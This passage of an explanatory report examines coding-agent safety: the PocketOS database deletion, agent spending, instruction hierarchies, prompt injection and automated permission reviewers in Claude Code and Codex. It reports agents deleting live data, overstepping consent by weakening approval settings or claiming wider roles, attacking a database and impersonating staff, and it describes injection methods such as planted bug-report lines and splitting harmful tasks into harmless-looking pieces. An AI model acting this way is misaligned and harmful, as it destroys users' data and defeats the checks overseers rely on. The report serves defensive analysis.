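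The agent's "confession" is weak evidence of why it acted. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and that agents tend to give users the answer they seem to want. One rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive git commands, which Crane says matched both Cursor's published instructions and the project's own. But that rule didn't mention storage, and an instruction to the model couldn't have stopped the request.

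Critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane answered, according to Information Age, "Didn't give it access, it found it." This makes little practical difference, because an agent can use any working token in a file it can read. Crane's complaint about the token is more persuasive, since PocketOS could hardly protect itself from permissions it didn't know the token had.

Limiting the token to the staging environment would have prevented the loss, as would keeping it out of files the agent could open. A list of permitted domains might not have helped, since an agent working on a Railway staging environment has good reason to contact Railway. Crane doesn't describe Cursor's sandbox or approval settings, so readers of the post can't tell whether stricter settings would have stopped the request.

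Within days, Railway responded to the incident by delaying deletions made through its API by 48 hours (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May 2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make clearer what each token can do. Later that month, Railway (2026) added a setting that restricts deployments to code from approved GitHub organisations.

The 48-hour delay is a strong fix for this kind of accident because it works whichever agent, token or command causes the deletion, but someone has to notice the deletion in time. Railway's tokens also apparently still can't be restricted to read-only access. In an undated forum thread, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, dimau asked for a read-only token for an agent, and another user replied that Railway has none. That user suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which is the kind of protection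 that failed at PocketOS.

Cursor and Anthropic gave no public explanation in the days after the deletion. ABC News asked both companies for comment and reported no answer. Tom's Hardware had also seen no statement from either when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), its article on the recovery.

Similar accidents have since happened with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, says that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and that backups saved only part of the data. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

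### Letting an agent open accounts and spend money

PocketOS's agent used a token that a person had created. Six days after the deletion, Cloudflare (2026) announced a way for agents to obtain their own. Cloudflare hosts websites and sells domain names. It designed the protocol with the payments company Stripe, as part of a Stripe product called Stripe Projects. An agent can use it to go from having no hosting account to running a live website at a new address:

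1. The user signs in to Stripe, starts a project with Stripe's command-line tool, and asks the agent to build and deploy something.
2. In the discovery step, the agent requests a catalogue of services and picks what it needs, such as a domain registration.
3. In the authorisation step, Stripe vouches for the user's identity. Cloudflare creates an account if the user has none and returns an API token, which Stripe's tool stores and the agent can use.
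4. In the payment step, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token with which to bill the user. The agent never receives the card number.
5. The agent registers the domain and deploys the site.

The user must still accept Cloudflare's terms of service. A user who already has a Cloudflare account must also grant the agent access to it, and a user with no payment method on file at Stripe must add one. After making the request, a Stripe customer who has a card on file and is new to Cloudflare may only need to accept the terms. The agent can ask for approval at other points, but the protocol doesn't require a person to look at the finished site before it goes live.

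By default, Stripe limits an agent to $100 a month with each provider. This protects the user if the agent registers dozens of unneeded domains, but an agent that signs up with five providers could still spend $500 a month. Users can raise the limit, and Cloudflare suggests that those who do set budget alerts. These are weaker than a cap if they only notify the user.

An agent also must not be able to change its own budget. In the Railway forum post *Prevent agents from modifying spending limits in the CLI*, shifting-void worried that an agent signed in through Railway's command-line tool could change the user's spending limit. Changing the limit needs its own permission, because the limit offers little protection if the credential that lets an agent spend money also lets it raise the limit.

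Cloudflare's announcement discusses accidental overspending but not deliberate abuse, which a spending limit does little to prevent. Many domains cost around ten dollars a year, so someone using an agent to set up fake login pages could register several each month without reaching the $100 limit. Having to open accounts and enter card details by hand used to slow such people down, and the protocol removes much of that work for them as well as for honest users.

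Tying each new account to a Stripe user offers some protection, because Stripe can identify and suspend that user. However, Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to play the same role as Stripe. An abuser would look for the platform with the weakest identity checks, and Cloudflare would then have to catch the abuse itself by examining accounts and sites.

### When users switch the protection off

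Each of these limits interrupts somebody's work, and most products let the user remove them. Codex has an option that turns off both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Its full name contains the word "dangerously", but it also has a short alias, "yolo". Using it is sometimes reasonable, for example inside a container, where the Linux sandbox may not work. OpenAI advises users in that case to rely on the container as the boundary and turn off the inner sandbox, but warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials.

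Vyskočil and colleagues expect most programmers who face constant confirmation requests to eventually choose "allow all" or look for a way round them. They have no measurements to support this, but it fits with the third of programmers who admitted to Salerno and colleagues that they had grown less careful. A prompt at every step also removes much of an agent's value, because the agent can no longer work through errors without help.

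OpenAI and NVIDIA's testers differ on how far to spare users repeated approval prompts. OpenAI's Codex lets a user approve a type of action for the rest of a session. NVIDIA's testers recommend that a harness never remember an approval for an action that crosses the sandbox boundary, because an attacker could exploit the same permission later. Their stricter rule is safer on any single request, but it produces more prompts, and the testers acknowledge that people approve prompts by habit. The rule makes sense only if the sandbox allows ordinary work, so that requests to cross the boundary are rare. To achieve this, they recommend allowing free access within the project, permitting a few specific exceptions, and asking the user about the rest. They also recommend a company-wide list of forbidden actions that overrides any approval.

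Terok, an open-source system built by Vyskočil and colleagues, lets the agent work inside a container without step-by-step approval. It treats everything the agent reads and writes as untrusted and places the safeguards outside the container. Its designers assume in their analysis that the agent cannot escape the container.

A sealed container suits writing code better than releasing it. An agent can edit and test inside one for hours, but it can't publish a package or redeploy a service unless someone opens the container. A company that releases software many times a day will feel the most pressure to leave it open.

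## How chains of instructions lead to misuse

An agent that releases software needs some access that a sandbox can't remove, so its safety also depends on whose instructions it follows. In the running example, the programmer types one sentence, but the agent reads thousands of lines from other people and programs before it uploads version 2.4.1. Some of those lines are instructions, such as the steps for running the tests in a README file or a suggested command in an error message. The customer's bug report may also contain an order that nobody at the company would approve.

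Misuse can occur when an agent gives an instruction more authority than its author has. It can also occur when instructions that are each legitimate cause harm together.

### Whose instructions count

| Source | In the running example | Authority it should carry |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained-in rules, such as refusing to help steal passwords | Overrides everyone else |
| Agent product maker | The coding tool's standing instructions | Binds the user, within the model developer's rules |
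| Deployer | A rule that a colleague must approve each merge | Binds the company's own programmers |
| User | The request to fix the bug, publish 2.4.1 and redeploy | Sets the task |
| Repository files | A README that names the test command | Counts only where the task implies it |
| Web pages | The outside component's documentation | None |
| Tool results | The bug report, an error message | None |
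| Other agents | A subagent's report on the component | None beyond what the user has granted |

Text that has no authority over an agent can still contain information. For example, the agent has to believe a bug report enough to look for the bug, but it shouldn't treat instructions in the report as orders.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions in six levels. Root rules rank highest and can appear only in the document itself. Below them are instructions from OpenAI ("system"), from companies that build on its models ("developer") and from users. Guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override, come next. The lowest level, "no authority", covers quoted text, attached files, tool results and the model's own earlier messages. A higher level overrides a lower one, and a later message overrides an earlier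 one at the same level.

OpenAI published a revised version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work.

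"Developer" here means roughly what the table calls the agent product maker. A company that deploys someone else's finished tool has no level of its own. If it keeps its release rules only in a repository file, they have whatever authority the user's request implies, which is a weak basis for controlling what gets published.

Anthropic's constitution, its public statement of how Claude should act and why, sets a similar but less strict order. In the January 2026 version, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from operators (companies that build on Claude) and from users, with trust in roughly that order. However, operators can't remove certain protections for users, and an operator that asks for something clearly harmful loses trust. Anthropic treats instructions inside documents and tool results as information, as OpenAI does.

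Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. The difference matters most when a party with real authority gives a suspicious order. Suppose the coding tool's standing instructions tell the agent to copy every project to an outside address. The agent should comply under OpenAI's ranking unless a higher rule forbids it, whereas under the constitution the order itself is a reason to trust the operator less. The two models might well act the same way, since OpenAI's higher rules cover privacy and lawbreaking.

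A ranking of instructions is easier for a deployer to predict and test than a model's judgement. Judgement copes better with orders that nobody foresaw, but a persuasive attacker can try to sway it. OpenAI tries to prevent this by telling its models not to let lower-level text affect how they interpret higher-level rules, even when the text makes a moral or logical argument. But OpenAI has also moved towards judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the revision partly by models' need to handle situations that their instructions don't address.

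Models don't fully follow either kind of document. OpenAI measured overall compliance with the Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those scores also cover things like tone and personality, so they don't measure how often a model follows instructions from the wrong source.

### Planted text that the agent takes as a command

Suppose someone attempts prompt injection by ending the bug report with a request that any agent reading it include a "diagnostic file" in the next release. The agent is about to build a release, and the request sounds like part of the repair. If the file contains passwords and the agent complies, the agent will publish them in version 2.4.1.

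Banning agents from following any instructions in files would stop this, but it would make them much less useful, because programmers expect an agent to follow the build steps in a README. OpenAI therefore treats a request for a new feature as implicit permission to follow README files, relevant code comments and AGENTS files, which hold standing instructions for agents. Its models should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently.

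The model also has to consider where the text came from. An AGENTS file in the project's folder deserves more trust than a file in the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none. But anyone who can edit a trusted file can add instructions that receive the same trust. If the company accepts pull requests from strangers, a stranger's change to the AGENTS file reaches any agent that works on the pull request's branch.

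Users can unknowingly lend their authority to hostile instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article without noticing that its last line is an instruction to search the user's email and forward the results. In another, a user tells the model to follow the instructions on a company wiki page that an attacker has altered. The model should question the instructions in both cases. The wiki case is harder because the user did delegate authority to the page, so the only sign of the attack is the content of the instructions, such as switching off two-factor login.

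#### Marking and screening

A product maker can mark untrusted text before the model reads it. OpenAI advises companies to put such text in a dedicated block, or in a structured format such as JSON, so its boundaries are clear to the model. Marking takes little computing time, but it works only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted. Useful build instructions inside that text also lose their authority, as hostile ones do, until someone restores it.

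Anthropic also screens tool results. In Claude Code's auto mode, a detector scans files, web pages and command output before they reach the agent. If a text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the detector passes it on with a warning to return to the user's request.

If the detector flags harmless text, adding a warning does less harm than deleting the text. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to repair a security tutorial full of sample attacks, which the agent has to read to do the job. However, this approach also lets hostile text reach the model. Anthropic therefore also relies on an automated reviewer that judges the agent's actions but doesn't receive tool results, so text planted in those results can't influence it directly.

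### Consent stretched to cover a larger action

An overeager agent can exceed its authority without an attacker's help. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, decided for itself that the job with the most similar name was the right one, and tried to delete it, although the job might have belonged to a colleague.

In the running example, npm might reject the upload because the package's settings require a second person to approve each release. The agent could take the programmer's request to publish as permission to change that setting, which would weaken a rule that colleagues rely on.

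Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the reviewer had allowed, it found that in most cases the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it accepted "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases it accepted the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

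OpenAI's 2025 text addresses the problem with an agreed "scope of autonomy", which states which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop to ask. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for permitted tools, a maximum cost and an expiry time. When the scope expires, the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. The agent may not exceed the scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI concedes that too narrow a scope brings back the problem of people approving requests out of habit.

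The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec adds rules about inferring what users want. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a preference the model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. The model also shouldn't turn a one-off request into a standing preference. In OpenAI's example, an agent with permission to pay invoices automatically still asks when a supplier's bank details have changed.

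Mowshowitz notes that the revision moved the instruction to control side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but acknowledges the view that it makes little practical difference, because users could already authorise a great deal.

Explicit instructions can also lead an agent to go too far. *Where the check lives* (2026) recounts an incident report from Epoch, a research group, in which 40 agents were given an impossible task and ordered never to stop or conclude that it was impossible. In three hours they made 36,411 calls to a decoy service. Their actions also included an attempted attack on a database and an impersonation of staff. The people who wrote the orders were entitled to give them, but had set no limit on how the agents could carry them out.

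### Tasks that look fully authorised to a subagent

An agent with a large job may start subagents, each of which is another run of the model with its own prompt. The main agent's instruction appears where a user's request normally would. Suppose the main agent has accepted the planted line in the bug report and tells a subagent to build the package with the diagnostic file included. The subagent receives neither the bug report nor the programmer's original sentence. A reviewer that compares the subagent's actions with its instructions will find that they match.

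Anthropic therefore runs a check when the main agent hands over the task. The reviewer still has the programmer's own words at that point, and the programmer never mentioned a diagnostic file, so the reviewer can refuse the handover.

Another check runs when the subagent finishes, because a harmless task can go wrong if the subagent reads planted text while working. The reviewer examines everything the subagent did. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning above the results but doesn't discard them, so a false alarm doesn't waste hours of legitimate work. For a release, though, the warning may come too late, since the subagent may already have uploaded the package. Auto mode also reviews each action as the subagent takes it, but by then the reviewer may lack the context to tell whether the user wanted the task.

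OpenAI gives more responsibility to the model that delegates. That model needs authorisation to start subagents, must keep them within its own scope, and must pass on any order to stop. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 text includes a new note that the model shouldn't use delegation or indirect action to get round a restriction. These rules are aims for training, so a deployer who needs these limits to hold must also give the subagent a credential with narrower permissions.

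#### Carrying the origin of an instruction along

A subagent could judge its task better if the instruction came with a record of who wrote it. A test version of Claude Code's Projects feature, which lets several sessions work together, attaches labels for this purpose. *Where the check lives* describes one label that identifies a brief as coming from another Claude session and not from the user, and another with a notice that a fellow session can't grant wider permissions.

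According to the post, nothing appears to enforce these labels, which are only text for the model to read. An attacker who can plant text in the model's input can try to persuade the model to ignore them. The harness would protect the user better if it stored each instruction's origin outside the prompt and refused any action that the origin didn't justify.

It is hard to keep track of where information came from through a long task. When an agent summarises the README and the bug report in one paragraph, it combines sources with different authority. The cautious choice is to give the summary the lower authority of the two, but then almost everything the agent writes soon counts as untrusted, and the harness has to ask for approval of ordinary steps. Anthropic gave up some information about origins for the sake of security. Its reviewer can't see tool results, so it can't tell whether the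 agent found a job number in a real list or made it up.

An audit trail can be useful even if it blocks nothing. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose one that runs from source data to final action, with an entry for each handover between agents. If a password file turned up in version 2.4.1, the company could trace the order back to the bug report and look for other releases that the same text had reached.

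### Harmful projects in harmless-looking pieces

A user who wants an agent to build a password-stealing package can split the work into smaller requests that don't mention the purpose. The user might ask for code that reads settings files, then for code that sends reports to a server, and later for help with publishing. Honest programmers make all of these requests every day. A user can also request a phishing site in parts, which can look like ordinary web design.

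Ranking instructions by authority doesn't help here, because every request comes from a user who is entitled to make it. OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. Its example is a shopkeeper asking about common shoplifting methods, and it accepts that a thief could ask the same question. OpenAI treats the thief's request as misuse by a person, which it handles under its usage policies and possibly through action against the account. This is sensible for a single answer, but less so for an agent that can also assemble the parts and publish them, because the finished package may reach strangers before anyone looks at the account.

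When a user splits a harmful task into steps, a reviewer can sometimes catch it by judging the steps together. Anthropic's reviewer treats a chain of commands as one action, so if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer judges what the script contains. This works within one session, but not when the user opens a new session for each step or spreads the steps across agents from different companies.

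The model developer could link sessions from the same account and look for a pattern. But it would have to keep and analyse more of its customers' work, and it would sometimes suspect honest people, since good programmers also divide projects into small, unremarkable parts. A registry or web host has the advantage of receiving the parts already assembled.

An agent can also divide a harmful project without intending to hide it. If the main agent assigns the code that reads settings to one subagent and the reporting code to another, neither subagent has enough information to object. Someone who can still see the whole plan has to check it.

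### Separating the plan from untrusted reading

Marking and screening still leave one model to read hostile text and decide what to do next. Some designs split those jobs. For the running example, the split could work like this:

1. A planning model reads only the programmer's request and writes the list of steps, including an upload of version 2.4.1 to npm.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the bug report and fills in a fixed form with the name of the faulty function and the error message.
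3. Ordinary code carries out the plan. It passes the form's contents along as data and never as new steps.

The agent can no longer act on the planted line about a diagnostic file, because the form has no field for extra files and the plan doesn't include any.

This design limits the agent most in the kind of work where agents are most useful. It works well for summarizing support tickets but poorly for debugging, where a programmer often learns what to do next by reading. If the error message shows that the fault lies in an outside component, the original plan is wrong, and the planner must either see some untrusted text or ask the programmer.

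A less drastic version lets the model read and plan freely but doesn't let it make the final decision. alokrm's *Keep untrusted content from authorizing agent actions* recommends that the application keep a record of each task with the user's identity, the purpose, the resources the agent may use and where its output may go. Code checks every proposed action against that record, which neither the documents nor the model's own plan can change. An assistant asked to summarise a ticket can't send email, even if text in the ticket leads the model to try. However, somebody has to write these records, and a programmer who asks an agent to "sort out the failing build" may not know in advance which resources the job requires.

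Researchers at Peking University tested a related design called CapScope, in which permissions come from outside the text that the model reads. According to *Where the check lives*, 3 of 75 injected attacks succeeded against CapScope, and 46 of 75 succeeded against a conventional list of forbidden actions. The mean time was 316 seconds with CapScope and 145 seconds with the list. Many companies would accept that delay for a release, but few programmers would accept it for every edit.

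### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most detailed recent comparison of commercial coding agents, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company. The testers used the public versions of Claude Code and Codex as of 17 July 2026. They ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions planted in material that the agent would read. An attack succeeded if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft, financial fraud or credential phishing.

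| Product and mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks off | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Codex's automated reviewer cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. In Claude Code, the models resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. The OpenAI model did worse on tasks that involved operating a browser.

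The testers withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, which gave the test some independence. They tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't among those in the results, whereas a determined attacker would tune them on the model being targeted. It is unclear which company this favours. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might transfer more easily to another, which would make Claude's low rates more impressive. But if Anthropic had already fixed Opus 4.7's weaknesses in later models, the attacks were aimed at gaps that no longer existed.

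No attack succeeded in the test's 720 runs, but ten runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, so the test is closer to 72 independent trials. Zero successes in 72 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4% for attacks of this kind.

Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results therefore measure the underlying models more than the full set of safeguards. The reasoning settings also differed, with the GPT model at its maximum effort and the Claude models at "high".

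The evaluation covers Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results in August, and Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change them. Both companies have also released newer models since, so the figures are a poor guide to which product is safer in December. The CapScope result comes from neither company, but it compares ways of granting permission rather than products.

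### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

The case for eliminating these attacks rests more on software design than on better models. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text from a web form could run as a command. Programmers can now reliably prevent this by sending commands and data through separate channels. A language model doesn't separate the two internally, but the software around it can. If alokrm's task record doesn't permit email, and the code enforcing that limit is correct, no wording in a ticket can produce an email, even as attackers improve.

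One reason to expect injection to become rarer but not disappear is that an agent has to let some untrusted text influence it. The bug report is meant to change what the agent does, so the agent can't rule out being misled by a false one unless it stops believing bug reports. A false report could convince the agent that a security check is the bug and that the fix is to remove it. The agent would then edit the code, publish version 2.4.1 and redeploy the service, all of which the programmer requested. It would do this without contacting an unfamiliar address or exceeding its permissions.

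The second argument is the stronger one for agents that write and release code. Designers can't remove hostile influence over work that depends on reading what strangers write, though they can rule out particular outcomes, such as an upload to a stranger's account. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

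A low success rate is also less reassuring when attackers can try repeatedly. At 0.09%, about one attempt in 1,100 succeeds, and anyone can post that many comments and bug reports on public projects.

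## Approving single actions: human prompts and automated reviewers

An agent restricted by a sandbox and narrow credentials can still take some consequential actions, such as uploading version 2.4.1 of a package to npm. The harness can stop and ask the user to approve each one, as most coding agents did at first. By the end of April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also offered automated reviewers that decide in the user's place. Anthropic made its reviewer the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August.

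### How carefully people read approval requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't show that they approve carelessly, because most prompts concern harmless commands. However, they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work. Some of those rejections are probably just preferences for another approach, but plans may also be easier to review. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, while permission prompts can appear every few seconds, each showing a line of shell code.

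Anthropic paid a research vendor to test people's attention to permission prompts. The vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

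Approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many prompts, accounts for part of the testers' poor result. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Since even 17% is low, showing people fewer prompts wouldn't be enough. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the automated reviewer allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

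Programmers' own accounts also suggest that many approve actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was highest for access to the internet or connected tools, at 36%, and lowest for reading secrets, at 21%. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

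Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The figures are self-reported and don't measure mistakes, since quickly approving a familiar, harmless command is sensible.

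Respondents who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to deployment settings without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Most permission prompts don't provide this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

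People cope with approval requests by rationing their attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. Three quarters paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is reasonable if dangerous requests look dangerous, but it fails when a harmful script has a harmless name.

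People did much better in an experiment that described each action's consequences in plain words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task, although none worked in the software industry. Their answers also varied with the stakes, as 88% let a simulated assistant phone an airport but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Their task was easier than the paid testers' in one respect, because they saw only 18 requests, 7 of which went too far, and so didn't have to find a single bad command among dozens of good ones.

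### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode sends only some of an agent's tool calls to the automated reviewer. Claude Code deals with each call in this order:

1. It applies the deny and ask rules. An explicit ask rule still brings up a prompt for the user.
2. It runs tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, along with calls that a narrow allow rule covers. It ignores allow rules broad enough to permit any code, such as one for all Python commands.
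3. It runs most file edits inside the project folder, on the grounds that the user can review them through version control.
4. It sends most other calls, including shell commands, web requests and the starting of subagents, to the reviewer.

The reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most calls pass this stage, so the check is fast and uses little compute. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. The second stage also released some calls that the first had rightly blocked, so the share of real overeager actions that the reviewer missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

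Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules on what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and skipping review on shared systems. A company can change these rules and list the repositories, storage and domains it trusts. Without such a list, the reviewer treats almost everything outside the current project and its existing code host as external.

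#### What the reviewer is shown

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds the tool results and everything the agent writes about its own actions.

An agent trying to finish a task can give a convincing reason for a step it shouldn't take. For example, if npm required a second approver for version 2.4.1, the agent might turn that setting off and explain that the request to publish implied permission. The automated reviewer never sees this explanation, only the programmer's original request, which doesn't mention settings, and the command that changes the setting.

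In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced the reviewer's decisions. The reviewer missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some context about the agent's surroundings. For example, it now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

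#### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the decision. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewer blocked the assignment because it exceeded the request. After a mistaken block, the agent usually has to retry once rather than stop, which matters in a task that runs for hours.

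Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, or stops if no user is present. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an action also fails if the company's server should have reviewed it but returned no verdict.

A reviewer could instead pass every doubtful action to a person, but would then depend on that person's attention. In the experiment with non-programmers, one group had such a reviewer. It flagged all seven overreaching actions, and participants approved 46% of them. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since a traveller may be glad of insurance they didn't ask for. However, people in another group approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

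Auto mode blocks a few actions even if the user asks for them. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox and must request approval to leave it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, when Auto-review is on, a second Codex agent answers these requests instead of the user. The second agent can't widen the sandbox or grant general network access.

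*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

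The snapshot is good evidence that Auto-review removes interruptions, although the proportions depend on how a company sets up its sandbox. It doesn't measure safety, because nobody reports how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more material than Anthropic's. Besides the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, it gets relevant tool results and the agent's updates to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. It can therefore check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's reviewer can't. But planted text and the agent's justifications for its actions can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and models attacking Auto-review found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They don't report testing the reviewer without the extra material, so it isn't clear which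 company made the better choice.

When the reviewer denies a request, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. It ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a denial only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can deny it again if company policy forbids the action even with the user's approval.

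Auto-review never examines an action that the sandbox already permits. This matters for releases because, if a company has opened npm's address for downloads, an upload may also reach the registry without review. OpenAI advises companies to add narrow exceptions to the sandbox instead of relying on the reviewer to approve routine requests. A company that follows this advice has to check what else each exception allows.

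### Why the published miss rates differ

Anthropic and several outside groups have tested how well auto mode stops dangerous actions. In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, as the first independent evaluation. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the action's target, scope or risk vague.

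| Reviewer | Test cases | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions by agents at Anthropic | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Auto mode | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | 12%, then 7% after Anthropic's changes |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% (OpenAI reports 90.3% caught) |
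| Auto mode | Ambiguous requests by Ji and colleagues | 81% |

These figures can't be used to rank the two products, because no two rows use the same cases. Trębacz and colleagues' results show how much the choice of cases matters. Auto-review stopped 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when the test covered running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data, but only 90.2% when they added destructive deletions and data tampering. They argue that many of the extra misses were too minor to deserve a block, which is a judgement about what belongs in the test.

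Some dangerous actions are easy to recognise without knowing much about the user. Sending a password file to an unknown address, for example, is wrong in almost any task. Overeager actions are harder to recognise because the same command may be what one user wanted and a disaster for another. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from overeager actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. The set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, so 17% isn't clearly worse than the 9.7% or the 11%.

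Apollo's attacks were meant instead to find weaknesses that Anthropic could fix. After Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the reviewer again on a second set that Anthropic had never had access to. On this second set, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, which is a real improvement against new attacks. The drop from 12% to 7%, however, also includes the attacks that Anthropic had studied.

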